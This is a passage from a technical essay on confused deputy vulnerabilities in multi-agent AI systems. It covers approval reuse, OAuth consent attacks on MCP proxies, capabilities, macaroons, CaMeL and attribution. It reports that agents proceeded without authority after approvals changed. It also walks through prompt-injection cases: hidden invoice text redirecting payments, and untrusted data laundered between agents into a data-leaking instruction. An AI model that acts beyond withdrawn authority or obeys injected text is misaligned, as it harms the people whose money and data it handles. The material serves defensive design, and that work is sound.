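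Karp offers a quick test for confused deputy vulnerabilities. Suppose Alice calls Bob's service and asks it to use Carol's. If Bob can't use Carol's service with Alice's permissions, there is a vulnerability. A gateway with a single all-purpose payment key fails this test because it can't pay with only the support agent's permissions.

The test is a useful warning, but it isn't conclusive. Mark Miller, another participant in the discussion, calls it a great heuristic and not a definition. The retailer's gateway could fail the test and still be safe if it always checks the support agent's limit first. Bob could pass the test by logging in to Carol's service as Alice, but that would give him all of Alice's powers for a task that needs only one.

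### A service that only returns verdicts

Some safety services hold no payment keys. They return "allow" or "deny", and other software carries out the action, as in the decision service Shaw tested. Such a service seems to have no authority that a caller could misuse.

If the payment tool carries out any request with an "allow" attached, then whoever can issue an "allow" has authority over payments. An approval that doesn't specify an agent and an action works like a bearer token. Suppose the support agent obtains approval for a $30 refund and attaches it to a request for $450. If the tool pays the $450, it is the confused deputy, even though the service was right to approve the $30 refund. The service would be the confused deputy if it stored its verdicts by tool name and gave the support agent an "allow" it had issued for the finance agent.

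*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents cases of approvals that covered too much. It examines 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the product went beyond what the approval covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, approval to run a command on one machine also allowed it to run on another. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

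Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Most also involve approvals by users, not verdicts from a shared service. But the mechanism is the same, because one part of the system approves a description and another carries out an action.

It matters how software matches an approval to an action. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, looks up each decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. If an amount in those arguments changes from $30 to $450, the fingerprint changes and the old approval no longer matches.

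An approval can also become wrong without anyone reusing it, as when the retailer lowered the finance agent's limit after a manager had approved an $8,000 payment. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight simulation steps later. Those figures don't transfer to payments, because the simulated conditions change constantly, while a spending limit may stay the same for months.

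Like Zhou and Zhang, Santos-Grueiro would check the approval again when the action takes effect. The system that carries out the action would do the checking. When a separate service keeps the approvals, it issues a reservation that names the exact action, expires soon and works only once. The payment tool would use up the reservation as it made the payment.

An approval is also valid only for the facts it was based on. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier then sends version 8, and the manager approves it but later withdraws that approval. A check that doesn't compare versions would find a valid approval (for version 7) and a current invoice (version 8), and would allow the payment. The payment tool should refuse because version 8 has no valid approval.

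In tests on small local services, the extra check took less than a millisecond. It can't help if an action reaches the payment system by another route. If the manager withdraws an approval, a reservation that the approval service has already issued may still work until the reservation expires.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that telling agents to check their own approvals is unreliable, although it would be simpler. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of its conditions changed partway through the task. When the agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were notified, these numbers fell to one and zero. When they had a tool for looking up the status but no notice, GPT-5.6 Sol's number fell to two, but Sonnet's was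 still 22.

### One client identity for everybody

The Model Context Protocol's guidance covers a confused deputy problem that arises when many programs share one identity. The version of 28 July 2026 is still current, since the next is scheduled for 30 March 2027 (official Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

The case involves a proxy that connects agents to another company's service. The other company knows the proxy by a single fixed client ID, whichever agent is behind the request. Suppose the retailer's staff use such a proxy to connect their agents to an online bookkeeping service:

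1. Maria, who works in accounts, connects her agent. The bookkeeping service asks whether the proxy may use her account, and she agrees.
2. The service leaves a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
3. An attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send replies.
4. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for this program, and she clicks it.
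5. The bookkeeping service receives a request with the proxy's usual ID, finds the cookie and skips the question.
6. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use Maria's account through the proxy.

Maria gave consent for her own agent, but the bookkeeping service recorded it as covering the whole proxy. The proxy then used that consent for a program she had never heard of.

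The protocol requires the proxy to ask for consent separately for each client, or program that connects to it. The proxy must keep a list of approved clients for each user and check it before sending the user on to the bookkeeping service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the reply. Maria therefore has another page to read whenever she connects a new program, and the page protects her only if she notices something wrong.

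The proxy must also make sure that the same browser gives consent and completes the login. Otherwise, the attacker could approve the program in their own browser and send Maria a link to the next step.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports flaws that allowed this attack on real servers at several well-known organisations, which fixed them in September 2025. It also explains that so many makers use one client ID because few login services let unfamiliar programs register themselves (only 27 of the 660 that Obsidian tested). It was easier for makers to register a proxy once by hand and let everybody else connect through it.

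The July version of the protocol discourages self-registration and recommends that each client publish a document about itself at a web address. Proxies that still allow self-registration remain open to the attack.

### Tokens for a named recipient

*Token passthrough* happens when a server accepts a token issued for a different service and forwards it unchanged. For example, the retailer's coding agent might send its bookkeeping service token to the gateway, which passes it on.

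The gateway may not be able to read that token, so it can't identify the calling agent or apply that agent's limits. The bookkeeping service may be designed on the assumption that the gateway has already checked the token. Its log may also attribute the request to someone other than the gateway that sent it. If a thief has stolen the token, they can easily send requests to the bookkeeping service through the gateway.

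The protocol forbids this. A token must name its intended recipient, and a server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. To call the bookkeeping service, the gateway must get a separate token from that service's login system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires the agent's software to name the intended server when it asks for a token, though this only helps if the login system supports the feature.

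A token issued for a named recipient is useless at other services, so a breach at one service doesn't spread as easily to others. A thief can still use the token at the named recipient unless it is also bound to a key.

The ban on passthrough also means that the gateway holds more credentials of its own, which is how the compiler's trouble began. If the bookkeeping service issues a token for each user, the gateway has to select the right one, and a cache fault could make it use another user's token. If the service issues one token for the whole gateway, every agent's request arrives with the same authority, so the bookkeeping service can't catch the gateway's mistakes. The ban is still worth having, because a gateway that verifies its callers can at least apply each caller's limits.

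### Spoofing, excess privilege and prompt injection

The confused deputy is easy to mix up with three other problems, partly because they often occur together:

| Problem | Example at the retailer | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The support agent, under its own name, gets the gateway to refund $450 with the gateway's payment key | Check the support agent's own right to make that refund |
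| Spoofing | The support agent presents the finance agent's key | Stronger proof of identity |
| Excess privilege | The coding agent holds a payment key that it never needs, and a bug in its code makes a payment | Take the key away |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in an invoice tells the finance agent to pay a different account | Check the account number against a list of verified accounts |

Tymshare's customer didn't spoof anybody, so a better login system would not have saved the billing file.

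Excess privilege is harder to separate from the confused deputy. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for limiting the authority agents can pass to each other, attributes confused deputy failures among agents to delegating more authority than a subtask needs, for longer than it needs it. Excess authority made Tymshare's accident worse, because the compiler could write to a whole directory when it needed only one file.

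But limiting the compiler's license to STAT would not have removed the problem. A customer could still have named STAT as the place for debugging output and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Even with only the authority its job required, the compiler would have used it for the wrong purpose. The finance agent likewise needs its power to make large payments, so the retailer can't protect itself by taking that power away.

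Some definitions, such as the one in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), limit the confused deputy to an agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content. This excludes Hardy's case, in which a customer simply typed a file name, and the case Reid and colleagues describe, in which an agent without permission for an action openly asks an agent with permission to take it. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to granting such requests, since developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

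Prompt injection can also occur without a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Neither condition depends on what the person who wrote the instructions is allowed to do. If a colleague who is allowed to delete a shared file hides text that makes your agent delete it, that is prompt injection, even though the colleague hasn't gained any new power.

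The two problems overlap when the hidden text gets the agent to do something that the text's author could not have done directly, as with the invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. That is too general as a definition, but it is useful to a gateway's designers because it focuses them on what the agent may do, which ordinary code can check, rather than on guessing which sentences in an invoice are malicious.

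Mellafe Zuvic likewise assumes that injection will sometimes succeed and examines what happens next. In sandbox tests of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, and the leading models 19%, though some leading models attempted it much more often than their group's average. A model with a deliberately planted flaw could make the same call without any injection, so the check on the call has to work regardless of why the model made it.

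Mellafe Zuvic's tool, ScopeGate, compares each call with limits and account lists that the model can't change. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that could read why its earlier attempts were refused. An early version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for meaningless results. The tool had checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, which is never true for that value.

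Even a correct check can only enforce the rules somebody has written. If hidden text causes the finance agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, the second payment is also to an account on the verified list and within the limit, so the gateway will send it to a manager just as it did the first.

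## Capabilities as a remedy, and their limits

Hardy's argument depends on requests that name a target without carrying authority over it. A *capability* combines the name with the authority, and programs cannot forge one. If a program accepts only capabilities as targets, its callers can direct it only at things they may use themselves.

### One table, stored two ways

The retailer's permissions fit in a table like the reference monitor's, with agents as rows and resources as columns. An *access control list* stores one column with its resource, so the payment tool's list records that the support agent may pay up to $50 and the finance agent up to $10,000. A capability system stores each row with its agent. The support agent holds a reference to the payment tool that works for payments up to $50, and the finance agent's reference works up to $10,000.

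With a list, the payment tool has to identify the caller before it can look up the limit, so misidentifying the caller leads to the wrong limit. If the caller presents a capability instead, the tool only has to check that it is genuine and covers the payment. A cache that confused two agents' names would then not change the result, though one that confused their capabilities would.

### Hardy's compiler and the $400 refund

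If Tymshare's system had used capabilities, the compiler could have started with one for the statistics file, STAT, and none for the rest of the directory. A customer who wanted debugging output would have opened a file with their own rights and passed the compiler a capability for it. Customers had no right to write to the billing file, BILL, so they could not have supplied a capability for it. Typing "BILL" would not have helped, because the compiler could not have turned a name into a writable file. STAT would have been safe for the same reason, and the compiler would not have needed a list of forbidden names.

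At the retailer, the support agent asks the finance agent to pay a $400 refund and sends its own payment capability, which is limited to $50. The finance agent presents that capability to the payment tool, which rejects the payment because $400 is over the limit. A $30 refund would go through. The finance agent uses its own $10,000 capability only for the finance department's work.

This works only if the finance agent uses the capability it received with the request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities to keys and warns that a person who tries every key on the ring at a locked door can still become a confused deputy. A language model trying to finish its task might similarly retry a refused refund with its own capability. It would be safer for ordinary code to attach the capability that came with the request, so that the model can't choose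 which one to use.

Handing over capabilities also creates a new problem, because the finance agent could give the coding agent a capability to pay $2,000 even though the retailer never wanted the coding agent to make payments. Critics of capabilities have long argued that nothing can stop rights from spreading like this.

### Three supposed myths

Miller, Yee and Shapiro call that criticism the confinement myth, and they reject two other common beliefs as well.

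Lists and capabilities can record the same table at any given moment, but they differ in how that table changes. Treating the two systems as the same is the *equivalence myth*. When the coding agent starts a one-minute sub-agent, a capability system lets it immediately hand over a few of its own capabilities. With lists, somebody has to add the sub-agent to the list for each resource. Lists therefore tend to name people and accounts, which change slowly, rather than individual running programs.

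Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that this difference reflects how people build list systems, and that a list could in theory name every running program. They consider another difference unavoidable. A list is stored with the resource and points to the callers, so callers need a separate way to name the resource. Tymshare's customer exploited a name of this kind, which carries no authority.

Most capability systems can limit who ends up with a right, contrary to the *confinement myth*. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to contact. If the finance agent has no connection to the coding agent, directly or through others, it can't give the coding agent a payment right.

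An influential argument for this myth, published by Boebert in 1984, involves two levels of secrecy. Programs at the upper level may read lower-level files but must not write to them, because doing so could leak secrets. In Boebert's attack, a lower-level program has a capability to write to a lower-level file and stores that capability in the file. An upper-level program reads the file, obtains the capability, and uses it to copy secrets into the file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro answer that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so reading a file yields only data.

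That answer doesn't cover the tokens that AI agents use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that Boebert's attack works when a capability is merely a string of bits, and a token is a string of bits. If a token appears in the finance agent's model context, the model can paste it into an email to anyone. The harness can restore some of the separation by holding the tokens and keeping them out of the model's context.

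The *irrevocability myth* is that nobody can take a capability back. This is strictly true, but the owner of a resource can arrange for the capability to stop working. Instead of giving the finance agent a direct capability for the payment tool, the retailer gives it a capability for a *forwarder*, a small program that passes each request on to the tool. The retailer can then turn the forwarder off, which disables the finance agent's capability and any copies the agent has given to others. Redell described this method in 1974.

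A gateway that all requests pass through is already a forwarder, but the retailer needs a separate forwarder for each recipient to cut one off without cutting off the others. Long chains of forwarders could slow requests down, but some capability systems have avoided this by recording where each chain ends.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Capabilities prevent callers from naming a target they have no right to use. Whether this prevents all confused deputy attacks depends on how such an attack is defined. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

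They model a program in which trusted code and an attacker's code run in turn, and choose a set of memory locations that the attacker wants to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of these conditions holds for the final value in each of those locations:

1. **No control:** the value would have been the same with any other attacker code.
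2. **Direct write:** the attacker could have written that value there with its own authority.

Without capabilities, Hardy's compiler fails both conditions, because the customer's input determines what ends up in the billing file and the customer can't write to that file directly. With capabilities, the compiler never receives a reference to the file, so the attack fails.

Now suppose the support agent can edit a note, *n*, and only the finance agent can write to a payment order, *p*. The finance agent's program has one line:

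*p* := contents of *n*

Whatever amount the support agent writes in the note, whether 400 or 450, becomes the amount in the payment order. The "no control" condition fails because the support agent determines the value, and the "direct write" condition fails because the support agent can't write to *p*. This is a confused deputy attack by the formal definition. Capabilities don't prevent it because the finance agent already had a capability for the payment order, and the support agent never named the order or passed a capability for it.

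An attacker can also succeed without supplying the value. In another of the paper's examples, trusted code writes 41 to a protected location if a setting is true and 42 if it is false. An attacker who can change the setting can choose which number is written.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do prevent all such attacks if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a capability to write to a location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. They call this restriction extremely strong and say it makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Under it, the finance agent couldn't have a payment capability.

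The definition is related to an older, stricter one called *non-interference*, a standard form of information-flow integrity. A program has non-interference if nothing the attacker can write ever affects protected data. Rajani and colleagues prove that non-interference rules out confused deputy attacks, but that a program can be free of these attacks without having non-interference. For example, if the one-line program runs when no attacker has a turn, there is no attack, but the program still violates non-interference because a different note would have led to a different payment order.

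Their alternative to capabilities is *provenance tracking*. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks a write to a protected location if that source is not trusted enough. If the labels also cover influence through "if" conditions, this prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, without restrictions on the program. But it also blocks some harmless programs, and a strict version would never let the finance agent pay an amount suggested by the support agent.

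Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers mark code as *endorsed*, meaning it deliberately accepts outside influence. For example, Tymshare's compiler has to base a customer's bill on the program the customer submits. The guarantee doesn't cover endorsed code, so a programmer at the retailer would have to write code to check that the amount is at most $50.

The disagreement with Miller, Yee and Shapiro is partly about what counts as a confused deputy attack. In the mailing-list discussion about Karp's test, William Leslie required that the caller choose the target. The support agent chose only the amount, so by that definition the copied note is not a confused deputy attack. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's claim that a caller can't point a deputy at a forbidden resource also still holds. But the retailer loses the $450 whatever the attack is called, so its gateway has to check the values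 in a request as well as the right to make it.

### Narrowing a token without asking its issuer

The support agent's capability covers any refund up to $50, but the finance agent needs it for only one order. The support agent could ask the payment tool for a narrower token, which would add a request to every handover. Macaroons (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) are tokens that the holder can narrow without asking the payment tool.

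They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The payment tool starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier for the token. Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, restriction *i*)

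The token contains the identifier, the restrictions in plain text, and only the latest signature. For the refund on order 7731, there are two restrictions:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "amount ≤ 50")

*s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "order = 7731")

The payment tool adds the first restriction and gives the support agent the token with *s*<sub>1</sub>. The support agent adds the second and sends the finance agent the token with *s*<sub>2</sub>. When the finance agent requests a $30 refund, the payment tool recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *s*<sub>2</sub>, and checks that the request meets both restrictions.

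The finance agent can't remove the order number, because the shorter token needs *s*<sub>1</sub>, which nobody can work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. Adding "amount ≤ 10,000" wouldn't help either, since every restriction has to hold.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. The support agent could add one requiring a manager's approval, and the finance agent would then have to get a second macaroon from the approval service. The payment tool can verify that macaroon without a direct relationship with the approval service.

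Macaroons have some weaknesses that matter for a gateway. They are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it unless a restriction prevents that. A limit of $50 applies to each request, so the payment tool must keep a running total to stop the finance agent from using the same token eight times. Verifying the signature requires *K*, which can also be used to create unrestricted tokens. A gateway between the agents and the payment tool therefore can't verify the tokens unless the retailer trusts it with *K*.

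*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also mentions Biscuits, another kind of token whose permissions the holder can narrow. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so a gateway could verify them without being able to create them. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) chose macaroons for a system of cooperating agents because Biscuits are larger and slower to process.

In CAPMAS, a central identity server reads the user's request, such as a question about a project leader's salary. A small language model picks out the permissions that seem relevant, and the server puts them into a macaroon, a token that agents can narrow but not widen as they pass it on. Narrowing was 30 times faster than OAuth token exchange, in which agents request a new token from the server at every handover, and the system used up to three times less bandwidth.

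Services still ask the server to verify each macaroon. CAPMAS also allows an action only if every agent in the chain has permission for it, which would stop the coding agent from using the finance agent's $2,000 capability. But the server then has to know which agents took part and keep a list of each agent's permissions, which in effect adds an access control list to the capabilities.

Choosing the initial permissions is the less certain step. For about 90% of requests, the model found every permission needed, in under 20 milliseconds, on collections with up to about 3,100 commands. For the other 10%, the agents would lack at least one. The initial set can also include unneeded permissions, though CAPMAS granted 99.5% fewer of these than a system that gives agents all of the user's permissions.

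### Revoking a token

A forwarder can't revoke a macaroon that agents present directly to the payment tool. Birgisson and colleagues list four other methods:

| Method | At the retailer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | The token expires after a minute | It still works for up to a minute after the retailer wants to withdraw it |
| Proof of freshness | The agent must show a recent confirmation | The agent has to fetch one |
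| Central record | The payment tool checks a list of withdrawn tokens | Every payment needs a lookup |
| Split credential | The agent must collect a second part before each use | The service that issues it must always be available |

The last three require some of the messages that macaroons were meant to avoid. A minute's delay may be acceptable for $50 refunds, but a $10,000 payment justifies a lookup.

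Narrowed copies of a token keep the original identifier, so if the payment tool blocks the identifier of the support agent's token, it also blocks every copy the support agent has handed out. This is convenient after a theft. To block only the finance agent's copy, the payment tool needs a way to distinguish that copy, such as an added restriction with its own serial number.

### Who used the capability?

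Access control lists make attribution easier than capabilities do, because the service must identify the caller before it can consult the list, so it has a name to log. A capability works for anyone who presents it. If the finance agent uses the support agent's capability to refund the wrong customer, the payment tool may record only that somebody used that capability.

Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, treat this as the one old criticism of capabilities that nobody had yet refuted. Their reply is a protocol called Horton, which places small intermediary programs between the parties. When one party gives another access to a third, Horton creates a separate, labelled connection for the new user. For the refund, it would work like this:

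1. The support agent's intermediary asks the payment tool for a new connection for the finance agent.
2. The payment tool creates the connection, labels it "finance agent", and seals it so that only the finance agent can open it.
3. The support agent sends the sealed connection to the finance agent with its request.
4. The finance agent's intermediary opens it, in an exchange that only the real payment tool can complete, and labels its own end "payment tool".

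The payment tool can now record the finance agent's requests under the finance agent's name. If the finance agent misbehaves, the payment tool can close its connection without affecting the support agent. The seal keeps the support agent from using that connection and getting the finance agent blamed. The exchange in the last step prevents the support agent from substituting a fake payment tool.

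The support agent could skip the protocol and give the finance agent its own connection. The payment tool would then attribute whatever the finance agent did to the support agent, which gives the support agent's owner a reason to follow the protocol.

Horton has other limits. Its protocol gives the payment tool no way to distinguish a separate "finance agent" from the support agent under a second name. A company can settle this with a register of its agents, but strangers on the internet can't. The records also don't prove anything to outsiders, because each party writes its own log and could put anything in it. Horton also requires the payment tool to take part in every handover, which macaroons don't.

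Horton was designed for programs that hold references to each other inside a capability system, but agents usually hold tokens instead. In *A thought on principals* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Karp writes that assigning responsibility is more direct when certificates serve as capabilities. A certificate can name its recipient, so the credential itself can contain the record of a delegation.

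### CaMeL

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that uses what they call capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the finance department asks its agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, which contains hidden instructions:

1. A *privileged* model reads only the department's request and writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and pay.
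2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter labels both values with where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before the payment, a policy checks the labels. It might refuse any account number that came from an invoice.

The hidden text can't add a second payment to the program, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. But the text can still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number, so CaMeL needs the labels.

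In CaMeL, a capability is a label on data, much like the provenance labels that Rajani and colleagues recommend, rather than a right that a program holds, as it is for Hardy. CaMeL's capabilities can therefore help with the copied note, where ordinary capabilities fail.

The protection blocks some legitimate tasks and slows agents down. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, it completed 49. The policies blocked at least 17 tasks, even though there were no attacks. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better on those. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its model has to write a whole program.

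CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, but a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed" covers the whole plan. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the program before it runs. They tested it on seven unsafe plans they wrote for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison isn't fair, because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, but it shows what kind of rule CaMeL leaves out. CaMeL's own checks are still needed because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown until the program runs.

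### Capabilities in the agent's code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original idea. In the paper, an agent writes programs in a restricted form of the language Scala, in which a program can reach a file or the network only through a capability. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects the program before it runs if any piece could use one it shouldn't.

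Secret data arrives in a sealed container. The agent can process the contents, but only with code that holds no capabilities and therefore can't send anything out. An agent could calculate a department's average salary this way, but the result would also stay in a container that only somebody with permission could open. A capability can also be limited to one block of code, so that it expires when the block ends and nobody has to revoke it.

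Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance. They assume that the agent's model may be hostile, but their method relies on the compiler and the capability library being correct. It also doesn't prevent hidden text from influencing the agent. If the finance agent has a capability to pay any supplier, hidden text in an invoice could still cause it to pay the wrong supplier.

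### CaMeL agents that call each other

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each of them.

In one test, a system made up of a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent was asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the database asked for the data to go to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. That model wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

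Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. The retailer has the same weakness if its support agent copies a customer's complaint into a request to the finance agent. The customer could exploit it just by adding a sentence to the complaint that asks for a refund on another order.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The first is the instruction, such as "refund the order in the attached data", which must not depend on anything a tool has returned. The second is the data with its labels, which the receiving agent's privileged model never receives. The interpreter enforces this split rather than relying on the agents to maintain it.

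The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed against it.

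They measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment:

| | All five models | The two strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of task success with CaMeL on each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Further loss with multi-CaMeL | 3.2 points | 0.85 points |

Most of the failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step after an unexpected result and can only follow the branches it has already written. All these tests ran without security policies, so the losses don't include harmless actions that a policy would have blocked, as in Nikolaou and colleagues' test. The attack results cover only attempts to change what the agents do, not attempts to alter the data they use, such as an account number.

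Multi-CaMeL also inherits a known gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, particularly when the program skips a branch that would have changed the value. This resembles Rajani and colleagues' example in which the attacker chooses between 41 and 42. Until somebody closes the gap, a customer's complaint could in some programs influence an instruction to the finance agent without the interpreter detecting it.

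## Tracing an action to the agent and person behind it

When a harmful action gets past every check, an investigator has to work out where it came from. They may want to know which credential the caller used, which agent caused the outcome, or who is answerable for it. People call all of these "attribution", but the answers can point to three different parties.

### One payment, three answers

Suppose the head of the retailer's northern unit asks its agents to pay the month's invoices. The coding agent converts the scanned invoices into a table and drops a decimal point, turning $90.00 into $9,000. The finance agent reads the table and requests the payment with its own key. The head of the unit approves it along with 60 other payments, and the supplier receives a hundred times what it is owed.

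| Question | Answer | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the caller use? | The finance agent's key | Replacing a stolen or misused key |
| Which agent caused the outcome? | The coding agent | Repairing the fault |
| Who is answerable? | The head of the northern unit | Explaining the loss and recovering the money |

The gateway's log correctly shows the finance agent's key. But an operator who relies on the key to answer all three questions will switch off the finance agent, and the coding agent will keep misreading invoices.

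Reid and colleagues call the search for the agent that caused an outcome *causal attribution*. It can fail because the records are incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to pick out even in complete records. Sometimes there is no decisive step. For example, the finance agent might pay a supplier on the last permitted day to save cash, while the support agent promises customers replacements because the catalogue shows more are coming. The supplier holds the shipment until it is paid, so 300 customers have to wait. Both agents acted reasonably, so an investigator can attribute the delay only to both together.

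*Principal attribution* is the search for whoever authorised the action. Reid and colleagues say it can fail in three ways: several principals share one credential, an agent serves several principals with no record of whose task was whose, or nothing links the agent to an owner. They also recommend deciding in advance who is answerable, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions. The retailer can then hold the head of the northern unit answerable for the $9,000 before anyone finds the missing decimal point.

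### Twenty agents on one key

Suppose 20 agents share a key and the log records only the key. Without other evidence, each agent is equally likely to have made a given call, so an investigator who picks one has a 5% chance of being right.

Other evidence can narrow this down. If only four of the agents can reach the payment tool, each of those four is at 25%. Or suppose the investigator checks one of the 20 agents and finds that its own records show a payment request in the same second as the disputed call. If the responsible agent's records would certainly show one, and any other agent's would show one by coincidence 1% of the time, the probability that this agent made the call is

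(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%

That is far better than 5%, but it relies on records that the agent keeps about itself, which an intruder could have altered.

The equal split also assumes that the agents are equally busy. If one agent makes half of all calls, the probability that it made a given call starts at 50%, and the other 19 start at about 2.6% each. The busiest agent is then the best guess for any call, even one made by a rarely used agent that somebody has tampered with.

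With 20 separate keys, the log would show which key was used, and the main remaining doubt would be whether somebody else had used it. Reid and colleagues want identifiers at the instance layer of an agent's identity, so that even copies of the same agent can be told apart.

### Acting for someone or as someone

A separate key identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. An extension of OAuth can identify both in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a service that accepts one token and issues another for the next program in a chain.

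It distinguishes two ways to act on another party's behalf. Under *impersonation*, the agent receives some or all of the user's rights, and the recipient can't tell the agent from the user. Under *delegation*, the agent uses some of the user's rights but keeps its own identity, so the recipient can see that one party is representing another.

Suppose Lena, who works in customer service, asks an orchestrating agent to clear a backlog of complaints. The orchestrator gives the broken lamp to the German support agent, which calls the refund tool. With delegation, the tokens would change as follows:

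1. Lena logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token with Lena as its *subject*, the party on whose behalf it will make requests.
2. The orchestrator sends Lena's token and its own to the token service. The new token still has Lena as the subject, and has the orchestrator as the *actor*.
3. The support agent sends that token and its own to the token service. In the token it gets back, the support agent is the actor and the orchestrator is an earlier actor.

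The refund tool receives a token with these fields, where "aud" is the intended recipient, "sub" the subject and "act" the actor:

```
{
  "aud": "refund-tool",
  "sub": "lena",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-germany",
    "act": { "sub": "service-orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

If the agents had sent the token service only Lena's token each time, it could only have issued a token for impersonation:

```
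{
  "aud": "refund-tool",
  "sub": "lena"
}
```

The refund tool can log only what it receives:

| What the support agent presents | Log line |
|---|---|
| Impersonation token | $30 refund, order 7731, by lena |
| Delegation token | $30 refund, order 7731, for lena, by support-germany, via service-orchestrator |
| Its own key | $30 refund, order 7731, by support-germany |

If the refund turns out to be wrong, the log line from the impersonation token makes it look as though Lena issued it herself. The token service may have recorded that an agent was involved, but the standard doesn't require it to. If the support agent uses its own key instead, the log line names the agent but not Lena.

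Sending both tokens allows delegation but doesn't guarantee it, because the token service decides whether to include the actor. The agents also have to exchange tokens at every handover. If the orchestrator lends the support agent its own token instead, the log shows the orchestrator as the actor. Horton has the same weakness when an agent lends out its own connection.

Lena's token can also contain a field called "may_act", which identifies a party that may act for her. The token service can then refuse an exchange requested by an agent she hasn't authorised.

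### Earlier actors don't count for access

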